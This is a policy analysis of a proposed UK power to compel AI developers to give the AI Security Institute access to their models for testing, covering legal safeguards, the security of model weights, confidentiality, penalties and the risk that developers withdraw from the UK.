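An AI statute should include the defence, because fining a developer for obeying its own government would not get AISI the model. But if the defence is too broad, a developer that dislikes a notice could ask friendly officials at home for a letter forbidding it to comply. This wording is an illustration and does not come from any bill or proposal:

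1. A developer has a reasonable excuse for not complying with part of a notice if doing so would break a foreign law or a binding foreign order, and the developer did not seek that order.
2. A request from a foreign government that the developer could lawfully refuse is not a reasonable excuse.
3. The developer must tell the public body about the prohibition within two working days, apply for any licence that would allow it to comply, and offer the fullest access that it can lawfully give.
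4. This section does not permit a developer to release a model before the testing window ends.

Paragraph 2 covers requests like the one the White House made in September 2026. Developers that feared displeasing the US government would object to the paragraph. Paragraph 4 is also harsh on a developer that has done nothing wrong, but without it a foreign government could get an untested model onto the UK market by forbidding the test.

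### The risk of theft

A copy of the weights on government computers gives thieves another target, even if every government involved approves of the transfer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a developer's weights and describes five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access, whereas a notice demanding a copy would increase the number of both systems and people.

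Developers' own security is not good enough either, according to Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports his view that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. This makes the stakes higher, but it also weakens the case against a second copy. If the chance of theft over some period is *p* from the developer and *q* from the government, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

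*p* + *q* − *pq*

Suppose *q*, the chance that the government's copy is stolen, is 5%. If the developer's own risk is 10%, the government's copy raises the total to 14.5%. If the developer's risk is 50%, the total rises only to 52.5%. These numbers are invented, and a real attacker would target whichever copy looked easier to steal. AISI might keep each copy for only a few weeks, which would lower its share of the risk. But it could hold models from several rival developers at once, and a single break-in could expose all of them.

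Little is public about AISI's security. Its job advertisements have required basic background checks and stated a strong preference for people eligible for counter-terrorism clearance, with higher clearance for some roles. It does not appear to have published an independent assessment of whether its systems could protect a frontier model from a hostile state. This is not evidence of weak security, because publishing details would help an attacker. The router mistake in its Zero Energy simulation exposed no weights, but it shows that AISI's specialists can misconfigure a network. Before anyone serves a notice for weights, the National Cyber Security Centre should inspect where AISI would store them and give the developer a summary of its conclusions.

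### Testing without handing over a copy

Remote testing on the developer's computers would be enough for most questions, but not for classified ones.

A secure room gives testers closer access. They would visit the developer's offices and work directly with the weights on computers with no internet connection, and guards would check that they left without a copy. Lawyers already inspect valuable source code in a similar way. But long experiments would be slow to run in a room with six desks, and the developer would still own the computers holding the test questions.

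A jointly controlled enclave is a sealed computer system that needs one key from the government and one from the developer. Its chips keep the weights and the test questions encrypted in memory, so in principle the government cannot copy the model and the developer cannot read the test. AISI could use it to ask secret questions and to repeat experiments on a version of the model that neither side could alter alone. The RAND researchers recommended this type of hardware for protecting weights, but in 2025 an attack called TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access and cheap equipment could extract keys from several of the leading designs.

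Each side would therefore want the enclave in its own country. If it were in the UK, the weights would have to leave the US. American rules don't usually treat sending properly encrypted technology as an export, but the enclave has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If the enclave were in the US, the weights could stay there, but British secrets would have to be sent to the US.

| Arrangement | What testers could find out | What would remain difficult | Effect of an order like June's |
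|---|---|---|---|
| Remote testing on the developer's computers | Most dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards | Anything that needs secret questions | British testers need a licence |
| Secure room at the developer's offices | The same, plus the effects of fine-tuning and signs of hidden behaviour | Secret questions and very long experiments | British testers need a licence, even in the US |
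| Jointly controlled enclave | Answers to secret questions, and whether results repeat on the same version | Experiments that the sealed software does not support | British testers need a licence |
| Intergovernmental agreement | Whatever the agreed form of access allows | Whatever the agreed form of access leaves out | None, if the US grants an exemption |

The agreement in the last row would only give permission, so the two governments would still have to choose one of the other methods or a transfer of weights. After the June order, a paper from the University of Surrey recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access instead of relying on commercial contracts. The UK and the US have shared far more sensitive secrets, including nuclear weapons designs under a treaty signed in 1958. Remote testing under such an agreement would be enough for most models, and AISI could use an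 enclave in the US for the few questions it could not show to a developer.

### What Washington has said

The Trump administration holds that the US should examine American models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to withhold these models from AISI. A senior official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners got access. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

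A UK statutory demand would fit badly with that view, especially one for weights. But the administration has been more flexible in practice. Butcher reports that it dropped the September request after lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times noted that Trump's opposition to binding safety rules also seemed to be shifting, after his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

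Washington might therefore accept British tests on American computers, especially if its own agencies saw the model first or at the same time. The UK should also ask for commitments that any new export order will exempt AISI's testers and that neither government will interrupt a test already under way. An executive promise would be quicker to get than a treaty, but a president could quickly withdraw it.

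## Legal safeguards on compelled access

A developer could ask a court to quash an access notice even if Parliament had clearly given the public body the power to issue it. Regulators that issue information notices already face limits on what they can demand and how they can use the answers. An access notice would need similar limits, but some of the existing wording would be poorly suited to AI testing.

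### Purpose, necessity and time

A notice must serve the functions of the public body that issues it, so it should state the risk being investigated, the question the body wants to answer, and why testing is necessary. A statute that required proof of danger would make the power useless, because the body can't show that a model is dangerous until it has access. It would be enough to require reasonable grounds for thinking that access would help to answer the question.

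A developer facing a penalty also needs to know exactly what to do, so the notice should list the model versions, the form of access and the dates. How much time is reasonable depends on the demand. A developer might create an ordinary test account in a day but need several weeks to prepare access to a model's internal activity.

### Would a demand for weights be proportionate?

The usual test of proportionality comes from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had banned British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court asked whether the aim was important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure was rationally connected to the aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked without unacceptably compromising the aim, and whether the benefits outweighed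 the harm. It quashed the ban, partly because the Treasury had singled out one bank for a problem common to others and had not given it a hearing.

Courts apply the proportionality test when a public body limits a human right or when a statute requires proportionality, as the Online Safety Act does for Ofcom's notices. Otherwise they usually ask only whether the decision was rational. An AI statute should therefore include the test expressly.

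If AISI demanded a copy of a model's weights to find out whether the model could break into a company's network, the demand would probably fail because a less intrusive measure would work. AISI answered that question for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 by testing the model with its cyber safeguards off, and the developer could cite AISI's published results.

The demand for the weights would be easier to defend if AISI needed to ask the model classified questions about nerve agents, because it could not send those questions to the developer's computers and a jointly controlled enclave might not exist yet. A court would still have to weigh the value of the answers against the risk that the weights would be stolen. AISI would have a better case if it planned to delete the weights after two weeks than if it wanted to keep them indefinitely.

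The Treasury's mistake also matters when choosing which developers to test. A public body that demanded weights from one company, but not from two rivals with similar models, would have to explain why. Choosing models at random could justify a routine API test, but not a demand for weights.

Courts would find the weighing easier if Parliament had said how much risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" as the first gap, ahead of the missing power to demand access.

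### Companies' human rights

The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' "peaceful enjoyment" of their possessions. The European Court of Human Rights counts intellectual property as a possession, so it would probably count a model as one too. But governments can control how owners use their possessions if the control is lawful and proportionate. In 2016 the Court of Appeal upheld plain packaging for cigarettes without compensation, although the rules left tobacco companies almost no use for their pack designs. A developer can still use and sell a model that AISI tests. Its claim that the government had violated its property rights would be much stronger if the government leaked the weights.

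Companies also have some protection for their premises and correspondence, though less than individuals have. The closest case to an access notice is *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), in which tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared. The Strasbourg court accepted that this interfered with the companies' rights but found no violation, by five votes to two. The officials had kept the copy sealed while the companies' complaint was pending, and would have to delete it after their review. AISI could adopt both precautions if it took a copy of a model.

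It is less clear whether an American developer can rely on the Convention while its model stays in California. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v UK* (2023), the Strasbourg court let people abroad complain about British surveillance because the alleged interception happened in the UK. The Convention would probably apply if a copy of the weights were on a British government computer. It might not apply if officials tested the model remotely on a computer in California, which is another reason to put the safeguards in the AI statute itself.

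### Legal advice and self-incrimination

Legal professional privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients for legal advice. It also protects documents created mainly for a reasonably expected lawsuit or prosecution. A model's weights and routine safety tests would not qualify. But if a model broke into another company's systems and the developer's lawyers commissioned an investigation, the report might be privileged. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the Court of Appeal protected interview notes and accountants' work from a mining company's internal investigation because the company reasonably expected prosecution.

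Privilege would protect the lawyers' report but not the model's behaviour, so the public body could still run its own tests. It should be careful with logs of internal use, since the developer's legal department may have used the model to help with confidential advice. An independent barrister could review disputed files while the developer hands over the rest.

The privilege against self-incrimination lets people and companies refuse to give answers that might expose them to prosecution. Parliament can override it, but often limits how prosecutors can use the answers. These limits follow *Saunders v UK* (1996), in which prosecutors used a former Guinness chief executive's compelled answers at his trial. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair, but said the privilege does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as breath samples or documents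 seized under a warrant.

The privilege against self-incrimination would not cover weights or existing logs. It probably would not cover new test results either, because they depend on what the model does rather than what its developer chooses to say. The Court of Appeal took a similar view of encryption keys in *R v S and A* (2008), although it accepted that a suspect's knowledge of a key might sometimes be incriminating. The privilege could cover an engineer's explanation of an incident. If the model had hacked someone, for example, the engineer might fear prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act. An AI statute should require engineers to answer but stop prosecutors from using the answers against them, except to prove that they lied.

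### Keeping results confidential

Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bans the financial regulators from disclosing confidential information about a business without the consent of whoever provided it and, if different, whoever it concerns. The ban covers information that a firm volunteered as well as information it had to provide. It also binds the regulators' staff, contractors and skilled persons, and anyone who gets the information from them. The Enterprise Act 2002 and the Communications Act 2003 have their own bans. Breaking any of these bans can lead to up to two years in prison.

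| Law | Whose information it protects | How long protection lasts | Main disclosures allowed without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 348, Financial Services and Markets Act | Anyone whose affairs the financial regulators learn about through their work | No fixed end, but stops if the information lawfully becomes public | To other regulators, ministers and the Treasury for listed purposes; for criminal and certain other proceedings |
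| Part 9, Enterprise Act | Individuals and businesses that the CMA and others learn about through listed functions | The individual's lifetime, or as long as the business exists | For certain statutory functions, criminal investigations and some civil proceedings |
| Section 393, Communications Act | Businesses that must give Ofcom information, including under the Online Safety Act | As long as the business operates | For Ofcom's functions, those of certain ministers and regulators, and criminal proceedings |

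None of these laws would automatically protect AISI's results. Part 9 covers only information that reaches a public authority through functions on a statutory list, so Parliament would have to add the AI statute to that list or pass a new ban on disclosure.

Copying section 348 into an AI statute would cause a problem because the section protects information that a regulator "received". AISI produces its own test results, and it is unclear whether it also "receives" them from the developer. If it does, OpenAI could have vetoed AISI's December report on the Astra models. If it doesn't, the ban on disclosure would not cover the most sensitive material AISI holds. The statute should expressly protect AISI's own results and give AISI a separate power to publish them.

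Section 348 also allows summaries that do not reveal information about any particular person. The exception works for a survey of 200 insurers, but if AISI reported that "one of three leading developers" had failed a test, journalists would soon work out which one.

The civil proceedings exception, as reproduced by Better Regulation, lets an authority disclose certain information for lawsuits "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". An AI statute with the same exception might help someone harmed by a model prove that the developer knew about the danger, but developers would fear that every test could supply evidence for an American lawsuit.

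### Freedom of information

AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can ask for its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to damage someone's commercial interests. But the department must release even this information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The public interest in secrecy would be strong for a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, and weaker for the fact that a popular model had failed a safety test.

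Section 41 gives stronger protection to information that someone else supplied in confidence, but it probably does not cover results AISI produced itself. Section 44 exempts information that another law forbids an authority to disclose. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn (2007) reported a dispute over whether Part 9 counted as such a law. Government departments thought it did, while the Scottish Information Commissioner did not consider the ban absolute. Tribunals have since generally sided with the departments, but an AI statute could avoid the dispute by stating how its confidentiality rules affect freedom of information requests.

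### Sharing results with regulators, spies and allies

A public body that compels someone to hand over information can normally use it only for the purposes for which the power was granted. AISI would therefore need the developer's consent, or a rule in the statute allowing the disclosure, before it could send the results of a hacking test to a bank's regulator. The rule should name the recipients, limit how they use the results and bind them to the same secrecy requirements as AISI. It should also apply within AISI's department, so that officials responsible for attracting AI investment cannot read a developer's test results just because they work for the same minister.

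The Counter-Terrorism Act probably already allows GCHQ to receive the results. A developer might reasonably worry that GCHQ would use a newly discovered weakness for spying instead of helping to fix it. The statute creating the notices could require AISI to tell the developer about any serious weakness by a fixed deadline, unless a minister and an independent judge agreed to a delay.

Sharing results with allied governments would need stricter terms, because a British court cannot punish a leak abroad. AISI should first get the recipient government's written promises on security, permitted uses and onward sharing, and check whether that country's disclosure laws could make the results public.

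The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gives some idea of what Parliament might accept. As introduced, it had separate clauses on requiring information and on sharing it, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). In October 2026 the government promised to restrict international sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Telecompaper reports. The same list would work imperfectly for AI because it would include France but not Japan, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri name both among the countries with bodies similar to AISI. An AI statute could instead let ministers approve particular testing bodies, subject to a vote in Parliament.

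### Other people's data

A developer's logs may contain a customer's medical questions or a bank's unpublished accounts. Data protection law allows disclosures that UK law requires, but the public body should still collect no more personal data than it needs. The developer could remove names before handing over logs, or testers could search the logs on the developer's own computers. If the testers need a customer's trade secrets, the developer should normally tell the customer first.

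Licences for training data often restrict who can see or copy it. Under section 50 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, doing something that an Act of Parliament specifically authorises does not infringe copyright. An AI statute should therefore expressly authorise the copying and protect developers from claims for breach of contract, although it could not stop a publisher from suing in New York. Testers will rarely need the whole dataset. To find out whether a model was trained on a set of test questions, they could ask the developer to search the training data and report any matches.

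### Approval beforehand or challenge afterwards

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires independent approval for many of its most intrusive powers. Before a minister can issue an interception warrant, for example, a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve the minister's decision that it is necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases, the approval can come up to three working days after the warrant is issued. Some notices to telecoms companies also need a Commissioner's approval. Refusals are rare, which could mean that officials prepare careful applications or that Commissioners defer to ministers too readily.

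Financial regulators, the CMA and Ofcom do not need a judge's approval for ordinary information notices. The recipient can challenge a notice in court afterwards, with both sides presenting evidence. A later challenge is usually enough of a safeguard for API access, because a court can end the test and order AISI to delete the results. It is a poor safeguard for weights, because deleting the government's copy would not help if someone had already stolen the weights.

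A company also cannot challenge an order it does not know about. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that government amendments to the cyber bill would let ministers order essential services to stop using a supplier without sending the supplier a copy of the order. The published notice would have to name the company receiving the order, but not the supplier. A secret notice to a cloud host about a developer's model would create the same problem for the developer.

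Prior approval therefore makes most sense for copies of weights and for notices that the developer will not see. It need not delay testing much. In the earlier timetable for a launch on 1 March, the public body had ten working days to decide whether to issue a notice, and a Commissioner could use three of those days to decide whether to approve it.

### Strict limits and the risk of stalling

Developers have good reasons to want these limits in the Act itself. Officials could misuse the power or expand it over time, and a leaked model could destroy an investment worth billions of pounds. Smith's concern about broad powers whose details are settled later is reasonable. Smith also complained that the government introduced its AI agents clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving probably one day for real scrutiny. MPs did have another chance to scrutinise it, because the Commons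 considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, raised a similar concern about another part of the Bill. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* includes his proposal to stop ministers from using regulations to change the consultation and scrutiny requirements for a code of practice. He also proposed regulating AI through a clause titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers".

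The safety argument against these limits is that a developer can use each one to delay access. Suppose the public body serves its notice on 18 January for the 1 March launch. The developer spends five working days disputing the wording, then ten on privilege and ten on proportionality. That takes until 19 February and leaves five working days for a 20-day test. If the developer had to raise all its objections together, disputing them could take ten working days, the same time it already has to prepare access.

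A ban on release until testing ends would make stalling much less attractive, because the developer would be delaying its own launch. The ban would not help with a model that the developer uses only internally, so those cases need firm deadlines backed by penalties. The following wording is an illustration and does not come from any bill or proposal:

1. An access notice must state the risk, the question that the testing should answer, and why less intrusive access would not be enough.
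2. A Judicial Commissioner must approve any notice that demands a copy of weights or that the public body will not show to the developer, and must decide within three working days.
3. The developer must raise all its objections within five working days, and must comply with every part of the notice that it does not dispute.
4. Making an objection does not suspend the notice unless a court orders otherwise, but the developer need not hand over a copy of weights until the court has decided whether to suspend that demand.
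5. The public body may publish its results after giving the developer five working days to identify trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

Developers might be unable to review thousands of files for privilege in five working days, but they could meet the deadline by identifying the categories they object to and letting the independent barrister examine individual files later. Paragraph 4 protects weights more than API access because mistaken access to weights is much harder to put right than a mistaken API test.

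## Penalties for refusal and the risk of withdrawal from the UK

A developer that has run out of legal objections can still refuse to comply with an access notice. It might expect a fine to cost less than a four-week delay, or it might prefer to stop selling to British customers rather than give officials access to its model. The size of the fine matters much more in the first case than in the second.

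### Maximum fines for ignoring a notice

Until the reforms of 2024, BAILII's *The Competition and Markets Authority (Penalties) Order 2014* (2014) capped the CMA's fines for a company that ignored an information notice at £30,000, plus £15,000 a day. A technology company could earn that much in minutes. The limits for businesses are now percentages of turnover, and the old amounts apply mainly to individuals.

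| Law | Maximum fixed fine | Maximum daily fine | Turnover that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10%, whichever is higher | No separate limit; fixed and daily fines share the same cap | Qualifying worldwide revenue |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | 1% | 5% of daily turnover | Worldwide turnover of the whole group |
| Competition Act | 1% | 5% of daily turnover | Turnover of the business, as defined in regulations |
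| Enterprise Act | 1% | 5% of daily turnover | Worldwide turnover of the businesses that the recipient owns or controls |
| Data Protection Act | £17.5 million or 4%, whichever is higher | None | Worldwide annual turnover |
| Financial Services and Markets Act | No fixed limit; a court can treat the refusal as contempt | No fixed limit | None |
| Article 101, EU AI Act | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | None | Worldwide annual turnover |

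The *Online Safety Act 2023*'s maximum penalty of 10% of revenue is less severe than it looks because Ofcom counts only global revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties*. Google's search revenue could therefore count, but its cloud computing revenue probably would not. For a company that provides no regulated service, the maximum is £18 million, whatever its size.

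The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* allows a 10% fine too, but only for breaking the main rules of the regime, such as a conduct requirement. Fines for ignoring an information notice are subject to the 1% and 5% limits in the table. The daily fine does not start to build up until the CMA has served a provisional penalty notice. Under the Competition Act, it stops when the CMA decides the case or drops it, even if the company never answered (*Part I Competition*).

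In financial services, the regulator can certify a refusal to a court. If the court finds no reasonable excuse, it can punish the firm and its directors as if they had disobeyed the court, with an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison. The FCA can also fine an authorised firm directly, with no statutory maximum.

Capping fines at a percentage of turnover works badly for start-ups. The digital markets regime's 1% cap has no fixed minimum for businesses, so a developer that had raised £4 billion from investors but sold nothing would face a maximum fine of zero. An AI statute would need to set a minimum for the cap, as online safety and data protection law do. It could also allow fines based on the cost of training the model. If a developer had spent £500 million on computing for the model, a 10% fine would be £50 million.

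For comparison, Hogan Lovells puts the proposed maximum in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill at £17 million or 4% of global turnover.

### What regulators have charged

The CMA fined BMW's German parent £30,000 plus £15,000 a day, the most the law then allowed. BMW's revenue in 2022 was about €143 billion, so a 1% limit would have permitted a fine of more than €1.4 billion, and the daily limit would have been nearly €20 million.

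The CMA first used its new consumer law fines against a much smaller company, Euro Car Parks. It sent the company an information notice in July 2025 and followed up seven times, by post, by hand and by email to the directors. According to Gordons' *CMA fines Euro Car Parks for failure to comply with notice* (2026), the company replied about three months after the first notice, once the CMA said it intended to fine it, and said it had thought the letters were fraudulent. The CMA fined it £473,000 in December. Blake Morgan notes that the CMA had not opened an investigation into the company or found that it had broken consumer law.

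Pinsent Masons reports that the fine was 75% of the maximum, which implies a maximum of about £631,000 and annual turnover of about £63 million. The CMA decided against a daily fine because the company had eventually taken significant steps to provide the information. CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket* adds that the company appealed and did not have to pay until the court decided.

Large technology companies have paid larger fines, but these have been a smaller share of the legal maximum. In 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50.5 million, mostly for refusing to report all the required information during the CMA's investigation of its takeover of Giphy, a library of animated images. The maximum was 5% of worldwide turnover, and the fine was less than 2% of that maximum. In 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for providing inaccurate data about parental controls. Ofcom fined 4chan £26,000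 for withholding information, about 0.14% of the £18 million it could have imposed.

A developer's lawyers will therefore estimate the likely fine rather than the maximum, and when it would arrive. The CMA took about five months to fine Euro Car Parks. A developer that ignored an access notice in January could launch its model in March and might not receive a fine until June.

### Comply, refuse or leave

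Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of £20 billion, of which the UK supplies 5%, or £1 billion a year.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of 1% | £20 billion × 1% | £200 million |
| Daily fine of 5% of daily turnover | £20 billion ÷ 365 × 5% | About £2.7 million a day |
| Fixed fine of 10% | £20 billion × 10% | £2 billion |
| UK sales lost by staying out for 30 days | £1 billion × 30 ÷ 365 | About £82 million |

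If a developer makes 5% of its worldwide turnover in the UK, a fine of 1% of worldwide turnover equals 73 days of its UK sales, and a fine of 10% equals two years. The daily fine, set at 5% of worldwide daily turnover, equals its daily UK sales. If the UK supplied only 3% of turnover, the daily fine would exceed daily UK sales, and the developer would lose money by refusing access while continuing to sell in the UK.

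If a 30-day pause in UK sales cancelled the notice, the developer would save £118 million by pausing instead of paying the 1% fine. The law should therefore require a company to pay any fine it has already incurred, even if it then pauses UK sales.

The developer's decision depends on three costs:

cost of complying = staff time + computing + cost of any delay + expected harm from a leak

cost of refusing = chance of having to pay × likely fine

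cost of leaving = lost UK profit + cost of closing or moving UK operations

Suppose complying with a notice for API access would cost a developer £30 million, and the developer sees a 50% chance of having to pay a fine if it refuses. If it thought the fine would be £20 million, refusing would cost £10 million on average, so it would refuse. If it thought the fine would be £200 million, refusing would cost £100 million on average, so it would comply.

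Suppose the notice demands a copy of the weights, and the developer puts the expected harm from a leak at £2 billion. It would rather leave the UK and lose a year of British sales than comply. No fine would change that, because a higher fine makes refusal less attractive compared with compliance but does not make the UK market more valuable. To keep such a developer in the UK, the public body would have to demand less or offer better security.

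The £82 million overstates what a 30-day absence would cost, because the developer would save the expense of serving British customers. If its profit on each extra pound of sales were 40p, it would lose £33 million. It would lose even less if it were short of computing capacity and could sell what it freed up to customers elsewhere. But a bank that had spent two weeks moving to a rival's model might not come back, which would add to the loss.

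UK staff and assets make it harder for a developer to leave. Google DeepMind would have to move or lose a large part of its research staff, while a developer with a small London sales office could close it in a month. A developer with UK assets is also more likely to have to pay a penalty, as Ofcom's experience with 4chan shows. If a developer has only customers in the UK, the public body could be confident of collecting, at most, roughly what those customers owe the developer.

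The developer's cheapest option may be to withhold only the new model from the UK. If a tenth of its UK sales depended on that model, withholding it for 30 days would cost about £8 million. The developer would still sell older models and keep its London office open, and it could blame the delay on regulation.

Whether this worked would depend on how the law defines the developers a notice can reach. Under the wording suggested earlier for foreign developers, a company that does business in the UK must give access to a model even if it doesn't release that model there. This makes sense for safety, because a criminal abroad could use the model against a British hospital. But it also removes the easiest way to avoid a notice, so a developer that objects strongly enough would have to choose between giving access and leaving the UK altogether.

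### Apple's encryption dispute

Apple's dispute with the Home Office is the best-documented British case of a technology company withdrawing a feature after receiving a notice. In early 2025 the government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain its ability to help with investigations. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud files on the user's devices. When the feature is on, Apple cannot read most of the files, so it cannot hand them to the police.

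In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) describes this as withdrawing the feature from British users entirely. Users elsewhere could still turn it on as of 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

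Apple stayed in the UK, and Martin suggests that it effectively complied with the order, since without the feature it can read the files and respond to a warrant. However, press reports at the time said that the order covered users worldwide. If so, withdrawing the feature only in the UK would not have been enough to comply.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and in August 2025 announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. That October the *Financial Times* reported that ministers had issued a new order limited to British users. The government refused to confirm any of this until 19 November 2026, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that confirming the notice would not harm national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges' remark that "anyone with even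 a passing interest" already knew about it. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice was lawful. A hearing on that question, which follows complaints by Privacy International, Liberty and others, is likely in the first half of 2027.

An AI developer could copy Apple by withdrawing only the product in dispute, but it would find the decision harder to explain to customers. Apple could say that it was refusing to weaken their security, whereas a developer that withdrew a model to avoid a safety test would make people wonder what the test might find. The developer would have a better explanation if the UK had demanded the model's weights, because their theft could harm customers too.

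### Other threats and withdrawals

In 2023 WhatsApp and Signal threatened to stop serving the UK over the Online Safety Bill. A clause in the Bill let Ofcom order a messaging service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, which both companies said would break their encryption. Signal's president said Signal would "absolutely, 100% walk". WhatsApp's head said WhatsApp would not weaken its encryption and pointed out that 98% of its users lived outside the UK.

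Neither company left. Ministers kept the power in the Act but told the Lords that Ofcom could use it only where suitable technology existed, so both sides could claim success. Because Ofcom had not ordered either company to scan messages, nobody learned whether they would have carried out their threats to leave. The threats may still have influenced the government's statement.

That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

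Meta did carry out its threat in Canada. A law passed in June 2023 required large platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers whose articles appeared on their services. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there in August and was still doing so two years later. Both services otherwise stayed open, so Meta gave up only the content that made it subject to the law and kept its Canadian advertising business. Google had made a similar threat but agreed to pay C$100 million a year instead. It had more to lose because people expect a search engine to find news.

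Meta had tried the same tactic in Australia in February 2021. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend its law. A partial withdrawal can be a bargaining move, and a government that gives way quickly may encourage other companies to try it.

Full exits are rarer and mostly involve companies with little business in the country. Imgur, an American image-sharing site, blocked UK visitors in September 2025 after the data protection regulator notified its owner of a planned fine. The regulator replied that leaving did not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches. Imgur is more like the message boards that Ofcom has pursued than like OpenAI or Anthropic, which have British staff and large British customers.

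None of these companies was refusing a test of an unreleased product, so the comparison with AI is loose. Their behaviour still suggests that a developer would probably withdraw as little as it could. It might delay a model's UK launch, or leave out a feature, long before it considered closing its London office.

### The study of delayed AI releases

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld 7% of their language model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU between June 2018 and May 2026, according to a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compares the dates of 375 releases with those in the US, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

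Seven per cent of 375 releases is about 26 in eight years. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, and only for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Meta accounted for a disproportionate number of cases. It delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU. Delays generally became less common over time, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

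The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation. The total of 68 seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially its rules on training models with personal data, and models that handled images, sound or live video were affected more than those that handled text. OpenAI's video generator Sora launched elsewhere first (Fortune, 2025) and reached the EU and the UK about 12 weeks later. The researchers attributed nine other cases to causes such as a shortage of computing capacity or a lack of support for local languages.

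This is reasonable evidence that regulation contributed to many delays, but it does not prove that regulation caused them. Companies seldom publish their full reasons, and a company that was not ready to launch might prefer to blame a regulator. The researchers also could not observe what would have happened without the rules. Comparing the UK with the EU helps somewhat, because the two have similar data protection laws and GovAI thinks stricter enforcement explains the EU's extra delays. But the EU also has far more languages to support, which could explain some of the gap.

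Smith uses the 7% figure to argue that regulatory friction is already delaying British access to frontier models. This fairly describes the past eight years, but not early 2026. Euronews (2026) went further, reporting that the study showed data protection rules "stalling AI adoption" in the EU, but the researchers measured when models became available, not how many people or businesses used them.

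The study is even weaker evidence about the effects of an access notice. The researchers found no strong sign that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, and *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the same. But the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study's data ended. Now that the Commission can demand access to a model, counting delays in the EU over the next year or two would be a better test. If developers accept such demands and keep selling in the EU, a threat to leave the UK over a similar demand would be hard to believe.

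GovAI also suggests that US national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation. Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June 2026 on the US government's orders.

### Graduated penalties and court orders

A public body whose only penalty is a very large fine might be reluctant to use it, and a developer would know that. With graduated penalties, the body could respond on the first day of a delay. It could send a warning when the developer missed the deadline for creating test accounts, charge a daily fine while the delay continued, and keep the largest fine for a developer that released the model without allowing the test. The daily fine should run from the deadline in the notice, because under the CMA's rule a developer could use up most of a testing window before the fine began.

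A court order can work faster than a fine, at least against a company with British directors or assets. A judge could order the developer to provide working access within days, and disobeying the order would be contempt of court. The CMA cannot get such an order for an information notice under section 100 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which covers its main remedies but not information notices. But the Information Commission can ask a court to order a reply to one of its information notices, so an AI statute would have a precedent.

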